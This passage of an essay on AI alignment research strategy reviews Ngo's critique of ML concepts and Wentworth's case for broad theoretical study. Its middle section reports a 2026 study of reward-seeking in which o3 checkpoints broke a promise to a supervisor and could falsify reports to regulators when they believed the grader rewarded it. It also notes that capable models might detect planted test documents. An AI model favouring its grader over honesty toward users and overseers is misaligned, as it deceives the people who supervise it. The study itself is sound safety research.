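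Richard Ngo, who was at OpenAI at the time, criticised the project internally. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Ngo (2026) argues that it was unpromising from the start because it stayed within ML's ontology, the set of basic concepts the field uses to describe its subject. In traditional ML, a designer sets an agent's goal through a reward function, so even "giving an AI an instruction" was an awkward idea. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, was awkward too. Ngo thinks the alignment community's concepts describe language models better, and that its members wasted effort translating those concepts for ML researchers.

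He doesn't say what the project lacked, but situational awareness is a plausible candidate. In the experiment, the labels are imperfect evidence about the right answer. A model that detected it was in training could also try to infer who wrote the labels and what that person would reward.

One commenter replied that the project had deliberately put alignment into ML terms so that ML researchers could contribute. They agreed that it hadn't worked out and thought this was somewhat predictable, though they hadn't been very confident of it beforehand. They also defended ordinary safety work at laboratories, arguing that the alignment of current models matters directly if AI soon begins to improve itself. Ngo had also called much of the field's vocabulary confused, including "scheming". Another commenter answered that the researchers they knew didn't treat scheming as a yes-or-no category, and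 that it was unrealistic to delay experiments until someone had a scientific account of honesty.

These respondents mostly concede that the project disappointed, but one disappointing project is weak evidence about experiments in general. Ngo also criticizes concepts more than methods. He credits ML researchers with making alignment researchers more precise, and grants that ML terms may have helped Owain Evans do interesting experiments on how models use facts from their training. His argument would be much weaker against an experiment that took its central concept from alignment theory.

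### Testing for reward-seeking

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, ran such an experiment in 2026. They looked for reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever the process that scores its outputs seems to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* traces the concern to arguments by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, and notes that signs of something like it are now appearing in models.

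Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, whenever a model's grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that tries to please the grader acts the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

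The team trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that describe the grader's preference as a fact, because a capable model may recognise the test if the prompt states the preference. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for that reason. The team therefore trained two copies. One learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learned the reverse. If the first copy uses style A much more often than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

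The team first tested the method on three versions of an open-weight model, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but it failed for the user-pleasing version on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because that training had worked less well. Redwood Research also supplied two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for one of these models, compared with 33 for its original version, and 15 for the other, compared with 2.

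Højmark and colleagues then examined saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. When a late copy believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it believed the reverse, it did so 9% of the time. For an early copy the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late copy was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents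 that gave it these beliefs, so the change came from learning that honesty would be rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

These results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and don't show how the released o3 behaves after safety training. The team also had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably, so if someone finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the method may have failed.

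### What is left of the 2021 premise

Shimi's premise was that the dangerous system doesn't exist yet, and this is still true of the superintelligence that MIRI fears. But the stronger conclusion, that there is nothing relevant to test, is much harder to defend than it was in 2021. Researchers can now measure what may be an early form of the problem, a failure that people first described by argument, and see it grow during training. They needed the argument to know what to look for, which fits Shimi's case for combining methods.

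The study also supports part of MIRI's case. Bensinger and colleagues warn that an AI can act docile when convenient without being docile, and o3's honesty did depend heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. MIRI could say it expected this and learned little, but it predicts only that training will produce "unpredictable proxies" of the intended goal. The experiment identified one such proxy and showed that it became stronger as training continued, and a developer needs to know both to fix the problem.

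MIRI's better reply is that measuring a problem is easier than solving it. Højmark and colleagues themselves suspect that training a reward-seeker to behave well may only teach it what graders reward. Looking inside the model may help, as Yudkowsky hoped. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changes the model's behaviour. But this result, too, comes from a model that people can still study safely.

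The method may also stop working on the models that matter most. It requires a model to believe false documents, and a more capable model might notice that someone had planted them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a commenter asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet uses such tests in training, so models have had no reason to distrust what they learn in training. If so, the method would stop working as models became more capable, and researchers might not be able to tell.

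## The alternative: broad study and work on the hardest problems

In 2018, Jan Leike advised people to learn research in ML and move to alignment once they were confident. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth instead tells newcomers to start by working out what stands in the way of alignment, then tackle it with whatever knowledge helps. Wentworth was living on research grants and setting his own agenda, and he wrote the guide for people who wanted to do the same.

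His main reason is that alignment is preparadigmatic, a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a field whose researchers don't yet share problems, methods or standards of success. Wentworth quotes Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer felt forced to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments mattered. In his view, finding the right way to think about alignment is therefore a central part of the job. A newcomer who trains in an existing approach may be learning the wrong one.

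Wentworth tells people entering the field to begin with two questions: what are the most important problems in the field, and how are you going to solve them? The questions come from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who used to ask the chemists at Bell Labs over lunch what the important problems in their field were, and eventually why they weren't working on them. In Wentworth's experience, the most common mistake among new researchers is having no idea what the main bottlenecks are or how their work would help.

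The answers don't have to match Wentworth's. He and Evan Hubinger once guessed that they would rank grant applications very differently but mostly agree on which deserved any money, because each would fund a plausible plan based on a view he thought was probably wrong. People also don't all have to start with the two questions. Steve Byrnes, now an established alignment researcher, took up the subject as a hobby, hoping to write helpful comments on other people's posts. His first ideas were bad, and the first fund he applied to rejected him, but another source later paid for his work.

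### Which skills come first

Wentworth recommends broad knowledge because, if the field's existing ideas aren't enough, a newcomer is most likely to find a new one by using tools that other alignment researchers don't have. He has drawn on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He thinks someone who knows programming, some ML and the usual blogs should still write up a new idea, but that somebody may well have had it already.

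One reader asked whether this meant choosing subjects for their rarity, since geology is rarer among alignment researchers than economics but probably less useful. The reader was advised to study whatever seems useful after an exercise in proposing alignment strategies and finding out how they fail. People who do this usually end up different enough from one another. Someone who finds that they are "literally only studying ML" should diversify, and probably hasn't taken the exercise very far.

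This route is no quicker than Leike's. The guide assumes roughly graduate-level technical knowledge, though not a doctorate, and by 2024 Wentworth had concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study. So both men put skills first but disagree about which ones. A doctorate may suit Wentworth's purpose badly because it narrows as it goes on. One student in the seventh year of a doctorate, whose thesis was unlikely to be useful for alignment, warned other readers to treat only the first couple of years as preparation.

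*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), addressed to the fellowship now called MATS, argues that independent researchers in a preparadigmatic field need to be unusually good at philosophy of science.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Three years after the guide, Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would find a good paradigm. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he accuses most of the field of streetlighting, or working on problems because they are easy rather than because they matter most. The term comes from the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. Wentworth takes the accusation as given, linking to arguments made elsewhere, and tries to explain why it happened.

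Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any likely bottleneck, but funders can see results much more easily than they can measure their effect on humanity's survival.

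An invented example shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose 50 people start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. In each funding round, a person has a 5% chance of visible results on the hard problem and a 60% chance on the easy one, and anyone without results leaves. After one round, an average of 2.5 people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one. After two rounds, the averages are 0.125 and 18, and there is about an 88% chance that nobody is left on the hard problem.

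This calculation leaves out the value of the work. The same number of people leave whether the hard problem is the key to survival or a dead end. Wentworth concedes that it is "totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". His story explains who remains in the field, but his claim that they are working on the wrong things depends on the arguments he links to.

Funders could also remedy this without choosing different people. If they waited ten rounds before judging anyone, then with the same numbers each person on the hard problem would have a 40% chance of having produced a result, and about 20 of the 50 would stay. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, a defender of MATS wanted something similar, with some fellows free to explore for one or two years without the pressure of six-month grants.

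Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, so he adds the example of Carol. She also works on eliciting latent knowledge and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees nowhere to start, flinches and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may say that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AIs will solve the harder one. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

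His solution is to recruit people who do see somewhere to start. He puts the required level at "roughly 'physics postdoc'", though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says a doctorate in ML doesn't give comparable general skill. When asked about this, he explained that he meant physicists' knowledge of applied mathematics more than their raw intelligence. People usually get started on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools. He wants the recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, and he names the theory conference ILIAD as an early example.

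### What his critics answer

A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. Working on a less important but tractable problem may be a better use of a career than working on a more important one that nobody can make progress on. Wentworth can accept that principle and still object to Bob's choice, because he thinks Bob's work contributes nothing to the problem that matters, so its tractability is irrelevant.

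Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, doubted that anyone can tell so early. For years, critics said neural networks were picking up only the surface of language. Many academics dismissed OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 when it was released, but it turned out to be a step towards much more general systems. Gao thought interpretability might be in a similar position. Wentworth basically agreed, and said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as seemed to be left.

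That is a large exception, because interpretability researchers need ML skills to run experiments on trained networks. Wentworth had also written that he didn't mean that only theorists make progress. His complaint is therefore about which problems people choose, and someone could follow Leike's training advice and still satisfy him by choosing a good problem afterwards.

Another commenter described the opposite error of persisting with a hard problem that turns out to be irrelevant, or with a doomed approach. Theorists disagree about what the hard parts are. Paul Christiano, who has done much of the best-known conceptual work, published 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky's list. Most of the theorists' views on this must be wrong, and many of the leading research agendas of 2018 have made little progress since. The commenter guessed that this kind of stubbornness had harmed the field about as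 much as streetlighting, in which case Alice was right to leave.

Carol is harder to assess. One reader doubted that people flinch as she does, because alignment researchers gain status by pointing out new difficulties. Others said they had seen it often. One of them had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety and said most were doing tractable and comfortable work, but that doesn't show why they chose it. Wentworth says that people who flinch will always find some rationalisation. Scientists often start with an easier version of a problem, and his claim leaves those with honest reasons for doing so no way to prove it.

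His account of where newcomers come from is also disputed. He blames student clubs in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates. According to a reply citing MATS's figures, only about 20% of its fellows over roughly four programmes had been undergraduates, and about half of those it accepts are working professionals. Student groups ranked sixth among its sources of applicants. The figures cover one selective programme and don't measure technical depth, so they weaken his account of the clubs more than his claim that recruits know too little.

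Nobody has properly tested the proposal to recruit physicists. A field-builder in France tried something close to it, seeking out mathematics olympiad medallists and students from the country's most selective university. The people who succeeded in the long run were those who cared about the problem, reasoned carefully and shared their work online. But these recruits were young and had years less technical knowledge than the people Wentworth wants.

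Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise ILIAD, was flattered by the praise but didn't want the conference drawn into what he called an "alignment culture war". He thinks theory is neglected and may be crucial, but he also called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly and said that research on debate, Bob's subject, is vitally important. In many possible futures, he wrote, theory comes too late or never produces results, while methods built on current ML succeed. He added that where theory does succeed, it will be by engaging with "pretty mundane, prosaic things".

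### Refine

Adam Shimi tried to train conceptual researchers directly. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that no existing approach looked sufficient and that the field needed many more people working on the problem from different angles. Most training relied on established researchers as mentors, and newcomers absorbed their assumptions along with their knowledge. Newcomers without a mentor got almost no feedback. Many people also believed the work had prerequisites that Shimi considered unnecessary, including an ML background. He thought a conceptual researcher could learn the relevant parts of ML as needed.

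His programme, Refine, ran for three months from August 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company. It paid five people to develop their own ideas. They spent the first two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people can learn about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas, discussed the assumptions and flaws with Shimi, and either wrote up each idea and dropped it or developed it further. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor to avoid steering them into an existing agenda.

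He wanted researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) he reported a result of "0/5" by that standard. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not ones radically different from established approaches. One was still developing theirs, one had found an opportunity in field-building, and one wanted to build more skills before working on alignment. Together they had published about 25 posts. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and several alignment researchers said the participants had come to understand the problem deeply.

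Shimi blamed the design. He had advertised on the usual effective altruist and rationalist sites, which would not attract linguists or sociologists. He had also selected people who each lacked something that independent work requires, such as tolerance for its emotional and material difficulties. And he wished he had started with a quick tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in people's models of alignment, because participants who already understood the problem would have got more from his feedback. This last change would be a partial return to conventional training.

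There was no second cohort because running one properly would have taken more effort, MATS was already training conceptual researchers, and Shimi thought his own research at Conjecture was more neglected. He had also begun to doubt the goal of creating new researchers, which he wrote leaves the question of what would solve alignment to the next generation.

Refine is weak evidence for either side. It had only five participants, lasted three months and had no comparison group, and few programmes of any kind would pass his test. The result fits Leike's warning about people who try to be independent too early, but Wentworth, who thinks the background takes years, would hardly expect more from three months either. A score taken at the end also doesn't capture what people do later. Gietelink Oldenziel, one of the five, later helped organise the conference that Wentworth admired.

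### Is there a theory to find?

Broad study is useful only if there is something general to discover about intelligence or agency. Richard Ngo argued in a 2026 history of the field that agent foundations is the only part of alignment that consistently aims for deep scientific progress. Like MIRI, he doubts that fixes for current models will carry over to future ones. Good scientific theories, however, have often held far beyond the cases that inspired them.

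One of his examples of deep work concerns cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if, and only if, it can prove that the other will. Two copies of such a program will cooperate, although the rule looks circular. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be "both copies cooperate". If P is provable, each copy will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can verify that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both copies cooperate.

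A commenter who shared Ngo's low opinion of most current safety work didn't see why results like this were so good. The commenter wrote that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any such theory has to rest on wildly simplified assumptions. Studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant to them. An early contributor to agent foundations, whose work underlies the main result on cooperation, called the subject "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" but didn't see much connection to the AI systems now in development. Today's language models don't choose actions by searching for proofs about one another's code.

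Ngo answered with examples from the history of science. Before Newton, physics would have looked too complicated for a law as simple as F = ma, and before Darwin, life would have looked too complicated for natural selection to explain. He argued that a subject people don't understand looks messy whether or not it is, and that betting that it really is messy has gone badly in many fields, though not all.

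His examples show that apparent messiness is weak evidence against a simple theory, but not that such a theory is likely, because a list of great discoveries leaves out the subjects where people looked for simple laws and found none. Even if simple laws do exist here, the history gives no reason to think a few researchers will find them before AI becomes dangerous.

Historically, theory hasn't clearly come first either. Another commenter pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Someone replied that James Watt's engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, but added that Black was more of an experimentalist than a theorist in today's sense. In his own guide, Wentworth advises theorists to sketch experimental tests of their ideas and experimenters to sketch the theory behind theirs.

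Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is an example. It holds, roughly, that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. If an AI's concepts match ours, getting it to pursue what we want should be easier. In the thread under *The Field of AI Alignment*, one reader cited an experiment in which different networks represented even unfamiliar data in similar ways. Another replied that the mathematics could be right and still not help, because a powerful AI might not rely on those concepts enough for anyone to find its goal and redirect it. People can test part of this on current networks, but they need ML skills to do it.

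Theoretical work may raise the same worry as ML research, that it could advance AI capabilities. Several commenters asked Ngo why a deep insight into intelligence wouldn't help companies build more powerful AI, since the best theories apply so widely. He said he had intuitions that agent foundations favours alignment much more than other work does, but called his lack of an argument for this "a deep gap that I'll need to bridge somehow".

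### The field a newcomer would join

Agent foundations remains small, and Ngo says work on current kinds of AI has received much more attention, talent and funding. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on theories of learning agents, thinks MIRI's history is partly to blame. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that anything resembling its approach was doomed. Kosoy thinks MIRI made important progress but engaged too little with earlier research.

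Work on agent foundations continues outside MIRI. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page lists new mathematics by Marcus Ogren, from April 2025, on infra-Bayesian physicalism, part of a theory of how an agent should reason when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses. In the 2026 exchange, one participant named four promising lines of theory, including the mathematics of how neural networks learn and using causal diagrams to define what an agent is. None was ready for use in real systems. Ngo replied that at least two of the four were agent foundations, and that none required hands-on work with language models.

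Funding was easier to get when Wentworth wrote his guide. In 2021 he said that the main fund for independent researchers complained of having too few good projects, and that an application took about a day. People discussing his later postmortem wrote more about short grants and how hard it is to fund people who may have nothing to show for years. Training had also moved towards experiments by then. One commenter said that BlueDot's widely used introductory course had dropped its agent-foundations module, and that they had put together a separate course to fill the gap.

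A physics doctoral student in the same discussion was almost exactly the recruit Wentworth wanted. The student believed AI was likely to kill everyone, had taught themselves the background for several research projects, and was willing to work for little pay under someone with large theoretical ambitions. The only option they had found was to apply to MATS, which they feared would mean streetlighting. One reply suggested a fellowship at PIBBSS, which brings in researchers from other disciplines. Another recommended MATS anyway, for the mentors and the arguments with other fellows. A third said MATS would use up the student's energy and teach them to want the wrong things, and that they should instead live on $30,000 a year and think about the problem from scratch.
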